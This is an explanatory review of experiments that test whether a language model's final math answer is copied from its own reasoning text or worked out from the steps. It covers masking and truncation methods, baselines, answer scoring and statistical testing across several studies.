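# How much a language model's correct math answer depends on the answer already appearing in its reasoning text

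## How a written solution becomes a final answer

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Each new token depends on the user's question and everything the model has written so far. A model usually writes out its working before answering a math problem. This working is called the chain of thought, or chain for short. The answer that follows it is the final answer, which is the part a grader scores.

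Writing out the solution first helps a model reach the correct answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) on grade-school problems. It solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained to write out its steps, but only 5.2% when trained to give just the final number. Models at the time did not always benefit, however. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) found that their models did worse on harder competition problems when they wrote out steps first.

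By the time a model gives its final answer, that answer usually already appears in its reasoning text. The model could copy it or work it out again from the steps. Both would produce the same correct solution, so researchers have to change the reasoning text and see what happens to the final answer.

### Writing the chain and reading it

The process can be split into two stages. The model first writes a chain of reasoning, then turns the finished chain into a final answer, a stage called readout. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) makes the same distinction, calling the stages "rationale generation" and "answer readout".

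The same network predicts every token in both stages, so the boundary between them is only a place in the text. Experimenters fix this boundary by giving the model a finished chain, often an edited one, as if the model had written it. They then add the marker that normally comes before an answer and let the model complete the text. This isolates readout well, but it can't show how the numbers got into the chain.

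Ordinary runs give limited evidence about whether a model copies its final answer from its reasoning text. Liu let three small models (1 to 3 billion parameters) solve 500 problems freely, and the final answer equalled the last number in the chain 96–97% of the time. But a tidy solution ends with its answer, so we would expect this match either way. Liu puts more weight on the problems the models got wrong, where the match was still 90.5–95.7%, and argues that a model working the answer out afresh would scatter its errors. The errors might not scatter, though, because a model that misreads the problem and sets up the wrong sum will reach the same wrong number whether it copies the result or does the sum twice.

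### Where benchmarks put the answer

Most of the experiments use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. The format of the answer matters a lot.

Cobbe and colleagues built GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, with solutions written by people. Each solution ends with a line containing "####" and the answer. In the example on OpenAI's *Dataset Card for GSM8K*, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. The last step ends "48+24 = <<48+24=72>>72 clips altogether in April and May", and the next line is "#### 72", so 72 appears twice before the final line. (The double angle brackets are calculator annotations. In the original experiments, a calculator supplied the result at that point.) Surge AI, which worked with OpenAI on the data, told the solution writers that "Jason has 8/2=4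 apples" was preferable to "Jason has 4 apples". Anyone who follows that advice writes the answer into the last step.

Many researchers use a different ending. In its description of GSM8K, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, formats the same problem to end with "The answer is 72". Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, describes GSM8K solutions as typically ending this way, though the dataset itself uses "####" and the sentence comes from the way people reformat it. The sentence is the final answer if the grader takes the number from it. If a researcher instead leaves it in the chain and then requests the answer again, it is an answer line, which puts the answer a few tokens away from where the model must produce it.

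MATH, the dataset of Hendrycks and colleagues, contains 12,500 competition problems. Its solutions put the answer inside the typesetting command \boxed{}, and the grading program compares the contents of the box with the reference answer, accepting equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2. The box is often part of the last calculation. One solution, about choosing marbles, ends with "1 + 6 =" and a boxed 7, where the total appears for the first time. The result of the last step and the final answer are then the same token, so the model has no earlier statement of the answer to copy from.

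A prompt can lead a model to state its result twice, once in its working and again in a closing sentence. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on Google's Minerva model, scored the MATH benchmark by searching for a closing sentence that begins "The final answer is". *Min-k Sampling* (2026) scores a 500-problem subset of MATH in much the same way.

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) instruct models to box the answer, extract it with a program, and check by hand any response where the correct answer appears in the reasoning but the program failed to extract it. They already regarded GSM8K and MATH as largely too easy for recent models. By 2026, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*,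 had also retired their competition sets because of saturation and worries that the problems had leaked into training data. The old benchmarks remain convenient for studying how a written solution becomes a final answer, since a short number is easy to find, hide or replace.

Reasoning models are trained on long chains of reasoning, which they write in a separate thinking span before they respond. The answer tends to appear early and repeatedly in that span. *Video-HopChain* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about videos and drafts a boxed answer inside the span, although the training reward depends only on the answer after it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the pattern in mathematics in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models and used another language model to mark every candidate answer. Depending on the model, between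 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens came after the first candidate. More than 90% of the later rechecks left the answer unchanged.

Kang and colleagues also cut chains off right after a candidate answer and had the model answer immediately. Its answer differed from the candidate in fewer than 0.5% of cases. This looks very much like copying, but the model had little reason to change its answer, because they had selected chains that ended correctly and contained the correct answer more than six times. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) counts from a different point, the earliest step where a trial answer matches the final answer, and finds that 41–52% of the reasoning tokens come after it. A trial answer can be correct before the chain states it, so the two ranges don't measure quite the same thing.

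### One problem in six versions

Suppose a model has to work out how many pencils are left if there are 3 boxes of 12 and 9 pencils are broken. It might write 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 9 = 27, then "The answer is 27". Each 27 in that chain is an answer token. The table shows the chain intact and five ways of altering it before the model gives its final answer.

| Version | Chain the model receives | Where 27 still appears |
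|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 9 = 27. The answer is 27. | Last step and answer line |
| Masked | 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 9 = [MASK]. The answer is [MASK]. | Nowhere |
| Stripped | 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 9 = 27. | Last step |
| Wrong answer line | 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 9 = 27. The answer is 31. | Last step |
| Answer moved | The answer is 27. 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 9 = 27. | First line and last step |
| Cut off | 3 × 12 = 36. | Nowhere |

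Masking and stripping are different tests, though people sometimes treat them as the same. Masking replaces every answer token with a placeholder. Stripping removes only the answer line, so the remaining steps still contain the answer.

Masking every occurrence of the answer can also hide information from the question. If 24 pencils were broken, the answer would be 12, which is also the number of pencils in a box. A program that blanked every 12 would therefore hide the box size used in the first step. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) addresses this by instructing a language model to mask anything equivalent to the answer, except where the chain merely restates the question.

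Even when the answer is fully masked, the remaining text can make it easy to work out. In "36 − 9 = [MASK]", both numbers are supplied, so a model could get 27 with one subtraction, without using the boxes or the question. A correct answer after masking therefore shows that the model did not need to see 27, but it shows little about whether the model can follow the whole solution. The same is true when the solution is cut off after 36. Liu cut reasoning chains off before the answer first appeared, and in 74–77% of the problems the models still got right, the answer was a single operation away from the last visible number.

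If the model must complete "Thus, the answer is" immediately in the cut-off version, it has to do the subtraction without writing it down. If it may continue freely, it can first write "36 − 9 = 27" and then copy the answer from its own text.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Suppose a model receives the chain with the wrong answer line and answers 31. Nothing in the steps leads to 31, so the model almost certainly took it from the text. From there it is tempting to say that the model doesn't use the steps at readout, and then that it never reasoned at all. These are three different claims:

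- The final answer was a copy of a number in the text.
- The steps played no part at readout.
- No reasoning took place at any point.

If changing the written answer makes the final answer change to match, that is good evidence of copying, but it doesn't show that the steps had no effect. A model might use the steps to work out which number is the answer (27 and not 36, say) and then copy that number. It might also compare the steps with the answer line and follow the line when they conflict. To show that the steps have no effect, a researcher has to keep the answer in place, corrupt the steps, and find no change in the final answer. Steps can also go unused without any copying, as when a model solves the pencil problem directly from the question.

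An experiment on a finished chain can't show that no reasoning took place, because it doesn't test how the chain was written. When a model writes the pencil solution itself, it can't copy the first 27 from an earlier one. It could have recalled or guessed the number, or it could have subtracted 9 from 36. There is some direct evidence for this kind of computation. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) compared a model's internal states across closely matched prompts and found that the model computes an intermediate result during the chain from the numbers that go into it, with no sign of that result before the chain begins. (The method had blind spots at the positions just before the chain, so it could have missed the result there.) Garcia's tests during writing also suggest that the model computes as it writes, since the answer was settled early in fewer than 5% of cases.

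A model that copies its final answer at readout could therefore still have computed that answer while writing the solution. A student who works out a sum on scrap paper and copies the result onto the exam sheet has still done the sum. Liu makes no claim about what happens while the model writes, and Garcia also limits the conclusion to readout.

### Early tests of what chains contribute

Researchers began altering chains soon after the technique became popular, mostly with broader questions in mind than where the answer stood.

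In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) edited the worked examples that a prompt shows a model before the question. On GSM8K, Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model solved 10.11% of problems when the examples had no reasoning chains and 27.37% when they had normal ones. It still solved 24.39% when the chains contained wrong equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7. It solved 21.46% when the chains had no equations, and 10.01% when they had equations but no surrounding words, which was no better than having no chains. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh concluded that the examples mainly show the model what kind of text to produce, and that whether their arithmetic is correct hardly matters.

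That finding is about the examples. The model still wrote its own reasoning for the new question, and that reasoning could contain the right answer. A model can see "5 + 3 = 7" in an example and still write "36 − 9 = 27" for the pencil question. The experiment can't show whether the model then copied its final answer from that 27.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested how much a 175-billion-parameter model's answers on eight multiple-choice tasks depended on the reasoning it had written. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. On AQuA, the model rarely reached its final answer before the last two sentences. In another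 test, they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to see whether the extra tokens alone helped the model compute the answer. This did not raise accuracy on any task.

Both tests remove the answer along with the reasoning, so the late jump on AQuA could mean either that the final steps were needed to work out the answer or only that they contained it. In a footnote on a third test, which reworded the chain, Lanham and colleagues explain that they avoided rewording all of it because the model "almost always states the final answer" near the end and would trivially give the same answer again. They did not apply the same caution to truncation or to the dots.

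Their remaining test introduced a mistake into one sentence and let the model rewrite everything after it. In their example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct result is 7.2%, choice D. They changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and wrote that the correct answer was "choice C, 4.67%". Its final answer was C. The mistake affected what the model wrote next, which is evidence that the chain matters while the model is writing it. But the new chain also ended with a new answer line, and the model may have only repeated that line when it gave its final answer. Garcia notes that none of this earlier work controlled for where the answer appears. In a later corruption test by Garcia with the answer line removed, most of the apparent importance of the last steps disappeared.

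## Setting up the test and its baselines

Before hiding an answer, a researcher has to choose a reasoning chain, where to put it, which problems to use, and how to get and score the final answer. Some of these choices can shift accuracy by tens of percentage points even with an unedited chain.

### Whose chain, and where it goes

The chain can come from a person, from the model under test, or from a different model. Human solutions are convenient because GSM8K supplies a correct one for every problem, but they have the model read text it would not have written. Garcia used human solutions for the main GSM8K experiments, keeping problems with whole-number answers and solutions of at least four steps.

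Testing a model on its own reasoning chains is closer to normal use, although those chains include its mistakes. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave each model only chains it had written itself, so a mismatch in style between writer and reader couldn't explain their results.

Researchers can give several models the same reasoning text by using a chain that another model wrote. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (Wang and Wei, 2026) tested eight pairings of a model that writes the chain and a model that reads it, including some in which the same model did both. The risk is that a strong model's chain may solve the problem for a weaker reader. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026), weaker models did significantly better on competition problems after receiving as little as 20% of a stronger model's chain.

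It isn't always clear which kind of chain an experiment used. One appendix of Liu's paper describes the chains as human-written, and another as the model's own. The main experiments seem more likely to have used the model's own chains, since Liu kept only problems the model had solved.

The researcher also has to decide where to put the chain. A chat model's input is divided into user turns and model turns. The model may treat a chain in the user's turn as someone else's work and comment on it or check it, but it continues from a chain at the start of its own reply. Liu put the chain at the start of the model's reply, added the "####" that comes before a GSM8K answer, and let the model write up to 32 more tokens. Wang and Wei inserted the chain as a response the model had already given, then asked for the final answer.

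With a reasoning model, the chain belongs in the thinking span. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026), a study of when to stop a model's reasoning early, gets an answer by adding the marker that closes this span, followed by an opening \boxed{, and giving the model at most 32 tokens to fill the box. These steps require control over the exact text the model receives. Garcia didn't test closed commercial models, partly because their standard system prompts often prevent a researcher from inserting a chain.

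### Forcing an answer or letting the model continue

Chen and colleagues tested three reasoning models with downloadable weights: OLMo-3.1-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model wrote ten reasoning chains for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, or 300 per model. Chen and colleagues then deleted, masked, reordered or added text in the chains and gave each chain back to the model that wrote it. They also ran parts of the experiment on programming problems and graduate-level science questions.

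The model gave its final answers in two modes. In free-generation mode, it could continue freely after the reasoning chain. In forced-answer mode, it had to continue from the words "Thus, the answer is". The table shows percent accuracy on AIME 2025 with the chain intact and with no chain.

| Model | Intact chain, free | Intact chain, forced | No chain, free | No chain, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
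| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.00 | 78.00 | 28.33 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.33 | 91.33 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.00 | 88.67 | 46.33 | 0.00 |

With an intact reasoning chain, accuracy differs by no more than a percentage point between forcing the model to answer and letting it continue freely. Without one, OLMo and DeepSeek get nothing right when forced to answer, but they solve 28.33% and 46.33% of the problems, respectively, when they can continue freely, because they work the problems out again from the question.

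Free generation can therefore hide the effect of damaging a chain. In free generation, OLMo scored 55.17% on the programming problems with its chain and 49.01% without it, so the chain seems to help only a little. When forced, it scored 55.91% with the chain and 7.64% without it.

Forcing has the opposite weakness, because a model that fails on the masked pencil chain may have followed the steps correctly and only lacked room to write out the last subtraction.

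Forced-answer mode is better for studying readout, because it limits the model to what it can get from the text immediately. Chen and colleagues use it for their main results. Free generation is better for finding out whether a model in ordinary use would recover from a damaged chain, but its scores should be compared with a free-generation baseline. If OLMo scored 30% on AIME after some edit to its chains, that would be a large improvement on 0% but hardly any better than the 28.33% it gets in free generation with no chain.

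Forced-answer mode also works only if the model has to stop after it answers. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 tokens in every run, so a model could complete the phrase and then keep reasoning. This might explain why GPT-OSS scored 4% with no chain but 12.54% when random tokens replaced the chain. Memorised answers might explain why both scores beat the 0.1% expected from guessing randomly among the whole numbers from 0 to 999, but not why the score was higher with random tokens.

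Forcing a model to answer without a reasoning chain gives a baseline near zero only when the answer is hard to guess. On the science questions, which have four options, the three models scored between 35.86% and 46.97% when forced to answer this way.

The words just before the answer can also distort the score. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision--Language Models* (2026) examines a setup in which the prompt ends "Let me think step by step." and the researcher scores the next token as the answer. At that point the model is about to start an explanation, so a low score may reflect the prompt more than what the model knows.

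### The question-only baseline

A model can answer some easy problems without a reasoning chain. On these problems, hiding the answer where it appears in the chain will have little effect, but that result doesn't show how the model reads chains. Researchers therefore first measure the model's accuracy when it is given only the question.

Garcia considers the results of any test that alters a chain uninterpretable unless accuracy with the chain exceeds question-only accuracy by a meaningful margin and a statistical test shows that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, passes easily, with an accuracy of 0.97 with the chain and 0.06 without it on 100 GSM8K problems.

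Some other combinations of model and problem don't pass. On 60 synthetic problems that Garcia designed to be hard to answer from the question alone, the same model scored 0.183 with the chain and 0.083 without it, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model of similar size, passed on the same problems, scoring 0.800 with the chain and 0.233 without it. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 23.1% to 91.1% on GSM8K when it used a chain. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, it scored 90.5% with or without a chain, so hiding answers in its chains for those questions would be pointless.

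A large gap shows that the model relies on something in the chain, but not which part. The 0.91 gap for Qwen 2.5-3B could come from the steps, the answer at the end, or both.

Question-only accuracy is hard to measure because models often reason even when told not to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 models to give only the final answer. On GSM8K and MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, 43% of the replies were longer than 16 tokens. A language model checked a sample of these longer replies and found a reasoning step in about two thirds of the sample.

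Ariel and colleagues compared requested direct answers with forced ones, for which they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and stopped the model after 16 more tokens. For Qwen4-Max, a commercial model with its reasoning mode switched off, writing a chain of reasoning appeared to add only 2.7 percentage points on MATH-500 over the requested answers, but it added 16.0 over the forced answers. Of the 20 published comparisons they reviewed, 16 did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in its supposedly direct answer.

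The wording of the request also mattered. On GSM8K, models answered at length every time when the prompt asked for the answer without mentioning working, and a third of the time when it forbade working "under any circumstances". When Ariel and colleagues forced the answer by beginning the model's reply for it, accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across all six wordings. Forcing changed one model's answers unusually, but it gives a much steadier baseline.

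The question-only accuracy of 0.06 measures how often the model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning. The model can solve more problems when it does write out its reasoning. In another of Garcia's experiments, Qwen 2.5-3B solved 49% of 300 GSM8K problems when it wrote its own chains. Question-only accuracy is therefore the right baseline only if the main test also prevents new reasoning.

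### Feeding back an untouched chain

The second baseline is an unedited chain. If a model wrote a chain and then answered 27, it should answer 27 again when it gets the same chain back. If it doesn't, inserting the chain has changed its behaviour, and a researcher can't attribute a later drop in accuracy to hiding the answer.

Liu runs this check for each experiment and sets a minimum of 80%. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B scored between 96% and 100%. Google's Gemma-2-2B scored only about 58% in two experiments, even though Liu had kept only problems the model had originally solved. Liu attributes the low scores to the way the inserted text interacts with Gemma's chat format, and excludes Gemma from the headline results of those two experiments.

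The figures for Liu's main experiment, which replaces numbers in the chain, are inconsistent. Gemma scores 60.4% with an untouched chain in the main results but 99.7% on the same check in the appendix. If 60.4% is correct, Gemma fails here too. Liu nevertheless keeps it in the comparison and divides the size of the effect by the untouched-chain score to make the models comparable. This assumes that the effect would have been the same on the 40% of problems Gemma got wrong as on the rest, which can't be checked from those runs.

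Liu also tested a version of Llama without the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. It answered only 6.5% of problems correctly with an untouched chain, but 98.5% once the prompt included four worked examples. The model could already use the chain but needed the examples to show it the answer format.

Garcia's results include similar warning signs. Phi-3-mini scored only 0.34 on GSM8K when given a complete, correct human solution that ended with the correct answer. When Garcia replaced the closing sentence with a neutral one, the score rose to 0.90. Something in the setup clearly interfered with the original version, so it is a poor baseline for judging the effect of any edit. Qwen 2.5-3B scored 0.88 when it was given its own correct chains with the correct answer line. A later score of 0.80 on those chains would therefore be a drop of 8 percentage points, not 20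 from a perfect score.

Wang and Wei check their setup by comparing its overall accuracy with that of an ordinary run. The two are close when the same model writes and reads the chain. Comparing the answers problem by problem would be a stricter check, since gains on some problems can cancel out losses on others.

### Choosing the problems

Liu started with the first 500 problems in the GSM8K test set and kept, for each model, only those it had solved: 335 for Qwen, 228 for Llama and 331 for Gemma. Liu excluded the rest because when a model gets a problem wrong, its chain may not contain a correct answer to hide.

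But keeping only solved problems raises the baseline to 100%, the maximum score. Qwen scored 100% both with intact chains and when Liu put wrong numbers in the steps but left the correct answer in place. The correct steps may have added nothing, or the visible answer may have been enough to reach 100%, leaving no room for the steps to help.

Liu tested a Qwen model that had not been trained to follow instructions, which scores lower, to see whether the ceiling was hiding a large effect. It got 73.5% when only the answer in the reasoning was intact and 75.5% when all of the reasoning was, a difference small enough to be chance. This makes a hidden large effect less likely, although a different model might process reasoning differently.

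The kept problems are also easier than average and differ from model to model, so some of the difference between two models' results may come from the problems. If answers are sampled randomly, a model may solve some problems by luck the first time, and its accuracy on the kept problems would then fall on a second run even with no change to the test. Liu avoids this by always taking the most likely next token.

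Chen and colleagues keep all 300 chains, including those that lead to wrong answers, so their scores with intact chains range from 78% to 91%. Including the latter avoids a ceiling effect but can reduce the measured effect of hiding the answer, because masking the correct answer does not change a chain that never contained it.

Selecting problems after seeing the results is riskier. In one analysis, Garcia started with 197 GSM8K problems that Qwen 2.5-7B solved with an answer line in the chain. The model got 121 of them wrong when a neutral sentence replaced that line. Garcia then measured the effect of corrupting the last steps on the remaining 76. Both versions of the chain therefore have a baseline accuracy of 100%, but the selection excludes the problems on which the model depended most on the answer line, so Garcia treats the result as secondary evidence.

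### Extracting and scoring the answer

A program usually has to find the answer in the model's reply, and that step can introduce errors. Garcia found that Qwen 2.5-7B often put a minus sign in front of the right number, giving −260 when the answer was 260. The table gives scores for the same 200 problems with and without a correction that ignores the sign.

| Scoring | Chain with answer line | Chain without answer line |
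|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.655 | 0.320 |
| Ignoring the sign | 0.990 | 0.990 |

Removing the answer line appears to cut accuracy in half with exact matching, but has no effect with the correction. Garcia uses the corrected scores, which seems reasonable because nearly all the errors were exact sign reversals. However, the correction would also accept a real sign error.

Garcia's program also evaluates simple arithmetic expressions when necessary. If a model answered the pencil problem with "36 − 9", the program could turn that into 27 and mark it correct, even though the model never did the subtraction. This matters most when the answer is hidden, because the model may have only the last step left to do.

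Chen and colleagues use GPT-OSS-120B to judge whether an AIME answer is numerically equal to the correct one. Ariel and colleagues score answers in two ways, strictly, which requires the right format, and by content. Human raters agreed with the content scoring on 98.1% of the answers that it accepted and the strict scoring rejected. Reporting both scores lets readers see whether an edit changed the answers or only their format.

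### Testing the difference

Researchers run the same problems before and after an edit, so the results come in pairs, which McNemar's test is designed to compare. The test uses only the problems whose result changed. It gives the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one if gains and losses were equally likely.

In one of Garcia's experiments, Qwen 2.5-3B received 300 GSM8K reasoning chains without their answer lines, first with the steps intact and then with the last third corrupted. Accuracy fell from 96% to 92%.

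| | Correct after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct before** | 270 | 18 | 288 |
| **Wrong before** | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| **Total** | 276 | 24 | 300 |

The model lost 18 problems and gained 6. The other 276 don't count because their results were the same both times. The exact version of the test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama, treats each of the 24 changes as a fair coin toss. Under that assumption, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6, in either direction, is about 0.023. A quick approximation, (18 − 6)² / (18 + 6) = 6.0, gives a p-value of about 0.014.

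This calculation needs more than the two accuracies. If the model had lost 12 problems and gained none, accuracy would still have fallen from 96% to 92%, but the p-value would be about 0.0005. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which runs the same 164 programming problems under 27 sets of instructions, also reports the ratio of losses to gains. That ratio is 3 in Garcia's example.

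A few changed results are weak evidence. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) skips the test when fewer than five results change. Even five losses and no gains give a p-value of 0.0625. Six changes can bring it below the usual threshold of 0.05, but only if they all go in the same direction.

The p-value also depends on whether the test counts differences in both directions. Garcia reports a split of 8 losses to 0 gains for two different models, with p = 0.0078 for one and p = 0.0039 for the other. The first p-value is two-sided and the second is one-sided, so the evidence is equally strong in both cases. If a researcher keeps only problems that the model answered correctly at baseline, gains are impossible, and random errors can show up only as losses.

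McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. The 300 AIME chains that Chen and colleagues collected from each model cover only 30 problems, and the ten chains for each problem are likely to succeed or fail together. Their stated margin of error, at most 2.9 percentage points, is calculated as if all 300 were independent, so it is probably too small. Averaging the ten results for each problem and then comparing the 30 averages would be safer.

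## Masking the answer in a solution given in the prompt

In *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested how much reasoning models depend on seeing the correct answer. They added the answer, or a solution containing it, to the prompt alongside the problem, then hid more and more of what they had added. Average accuracy fell from 84.75% with the answer visible to 28.17% with the problem alone. They concluded that models anchor to answers, and that much of their written reasoning may be rationalisation after the fact.

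The fall is large, but what it means depends on the problems they chose, which are unusual.

### Problems designed to trip up memory

In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese benchmark called RoR-Bench to test whether models solve simple problems or recite solutions they saw in training. Seventeen annotators collected familiar puzzles from the internet, then changed each one just enough to require a completely different solution.

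In an example from Yan and colleagues, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version they drive in opposite directions, and the correct answer is that they never meet. DeepSeek-R1 solved 86.46% of the original text problems but only 22.66% of the altered ones. Across all the models tested, the average fall was about 52 percentage points. (These were models from early 2025 or before.)

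Of the 158 altered text problems, 78 are mathematics problems and the rest are puzzles involving deduction, optimisation, common sense or game theory. DeepSeek-R1 recognised only 3.13% of the 32 problems with no solution as unsolvable.

Models may have failed some problems because they misunderstood the question. In one original problem, a police officer runs at 5 m/s after a thief who is 100 m ahead and runs at 3 m/s, so the chase takes 50 seconds. The altered version adds that the thief hasn't noticed the officer, and its reference answer is 20 seconds, which is correct only if the thief is standing still, a condition missing from the problem. When Yan and colleagues told models that the problems contained no errors and should be read literally, the score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 29.87% to 41.01%.

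GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, graded the answers because they can be sentences as well as numbers. Yan and colleagues checked 314 of its verdicts on o1's answers and found 20 arguable. In 12 of them, o1 had partly noticed the change but assumed something else was meant. In seven, o1 gave a different valid answer, and in one, GPT-4o made a mistake.

Supplying the reference answer to a problem like this therefore gives the model a result to copy and also shows which reading of the question the grader accepts.

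### How the answer was hidden

Wu and colleagues used only the altered problems. They tested ten reasoning models with the answer supplied and with the problem alone. The three conditions that needed a written solution could include only the five models that showed their reasoning: DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two versions of Grok 3 mini. The last column of the table shows every average recalculated for those five.

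| What the prompt adds to the problem | Published average (%) | Models | Average for the same five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 84.75 | 10 | 89.49 |
| A solution containing the answer | 76.96 | 5 | 76.96 |
| That solution with the answer masked | 57.85 | 5 | 57.85 |
| That solution without answer-revealing sentences | 46.46 | 5 | 46.46 |
| Nothing | 28.17 | 10 | 28.61 |

The solutions came from the first condition, so the models wrote them with the correct answer in front of them.

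GPT-4o received the problem, the solution and the correct answer, and masked the answer in the solution. Its instructions were to mask anything equivalent to the answer, including number words in English or Chinese, answers with units, decimals, fractions, ordinals, closing phrases such as "the answer is 4", and answers such as "cannot be determined". It had to leave restatements of the problem unmasked and keep all other wording and line breaks unchanged.

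A language model can recognise that "they never meet" and "no meeting takes place" are the same answer, which a simple text search can't do. But GPT-4o had to rewrite the whole solution to mask it, so it might have dropped or reworded something. Wu and colleagues report no check of how often it missed an answer, masked an unrelated number or changed other text. A program could partly check this by comparing the original and masked solutions, which should be identical outside the masks.

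Masking can also leave a wrong answer as the only one in the text. A model explaining the thief problem might mention the usual 50 seconds before settling on 20, and masking would hide only the 20. In a problem with no solution, a [MASK] in place of "cannot be determined" might suggest that a number belongs there.

The masked solution may still make the answer obvious, as "36 − 9 = [MASK]" does in the pencil problem. In the next condition, Wu and colleagues removed every sentence or clause that stated or unmistakably revealed the answer. In the pencil problem, that would delete the whole subtraction. Accuracy fell by another 11.4 points, but removing the working could account for some of that drop.

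The experiment also has no control for the damage done by the masks themselves. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment with such a control, using a model that answers questions about images. It compares masking the answer in the model's reasoning with masking the same number of random tokens, and tests how well the model's uncertainty identified its mistakes. One measure, a rank correlation, was 0.013 with the reasoning intact, 0.133 with the answers masked and −0.062 with random tokens masked. Random masking lowered the correlation, so gaps in the text can't explain the improvement from masking answers. The same control would show how much of the accuracy loss in Wu and colleagues' experiment came from hiding the answer.

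### Recalculating the headline result

The abstract of *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* reports that performance drops by 26.90% when the answer is masked, even with a complete reasoning chain. This figure is the percentage-point difference between an unmasked average of 84.75% across ten models and a masked average of 57.85% across only five. When both averages cover the same five models, the drop is 31.6 points.

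Wu and colleagues also report that masking the answer within the same solution lowers accuracy from 76.96% to 57.85%, a loss of 19.1 points. This smaller figure is the better estimate of what the visible answer contributed. Neither of the earlier figures measures the effect of masking alone, because the prompt that supplied the answer outright contained no solution. That comparison adds a solution and removes the answer at the same time.

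The masked solution raised accuracy by 29.2 points over the problem alone, compared with 48.4 points for the full solution, so about 60% of the solution's benefit remained without the answer. The version without answer-revealing sentences still raised accuracy by 17.9 points.

The loss from masking varied widely between models. DeepSeek-R1 lost 29.1 points, or 46 of the 158 problems, while each Grok model lost 10.8 points, or 17 problems. All the models could reason again before answering, so the Grok models may have lost less because they worked out more of the missing answers, not necessarily because they relied less on copying.

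Unwanted reasoning can distort other comparisons between models. Ariel and colleagues ranked 29 models by how much a chain of thought helped on MATH-500. When they forced the models to answer directly instead of only asking them to, the order reversed in 84 of the 406 pairs of models.

Wu and colleagues also let the models reason freely when given only the problem, so the problem-only score is a fair baseline. But their experiment doesn't isolate readout, because without forced-answer mode a model could correct the given solution or ignore it and start again.

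### When models don't take the answer they are given

For the same five models, accuracy also fell from 89.49% to 76.96% when the answer moved from the prompt into a solution. Faulty solutions may explain some of the drop. These models got about one problem in ten wrong even when given the correct answer, and Wu and colleagues don't mention excluding the solutions from those runs. The models may also have relied more on a statement labelled as the answer than on the same statement inside a solution.

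Other experiments suggest that reasoning models don't automatically accept a correct answer. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) inserted correct solutions to AIME 2024 problems into the thinking of three models, as if the models had written them, at different points including before the reasoning began. The models often kept reasoning and doubted or even discarded the solution. In one case, a model accepted the correct answer, 315, only after nearly 3,000 more tokens, apparently because it was running out of time.

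Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues rely heavily on individual examples and don't report how often models accepted the solutions overall. Their results are still evidence that models don't adopt every correct answer they are shown. The difference may be partly due to presentation, since a solution that appears to be one of the model's own attempts has less authority than an answer supplied with the question.

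### Setting the answer against the reasoning

Wu and colleagues also gave the five models prompts in which the answer and the reasoning conflicted. They took the wrong answer or solution from the original version of each puzzle, so it looked plausible but didn't fit the altered version.

| Answer supplied | Reasoning supplied | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 56.58 |
| Wrong | Right | 41.39 |
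| Wrong | Wrong | 8.10 |

Models scored 15.2 points higher when given a right answer with wrong reasoning than when given a wrong answer with right reasoning. Wu and colleagues take this as confirmation that models prioritize answers over reasoning. They still call reasoning essential, though secondary, because models given the right answer with wrong reasoning scored well below the 84.75% they achieved with the answer alone.

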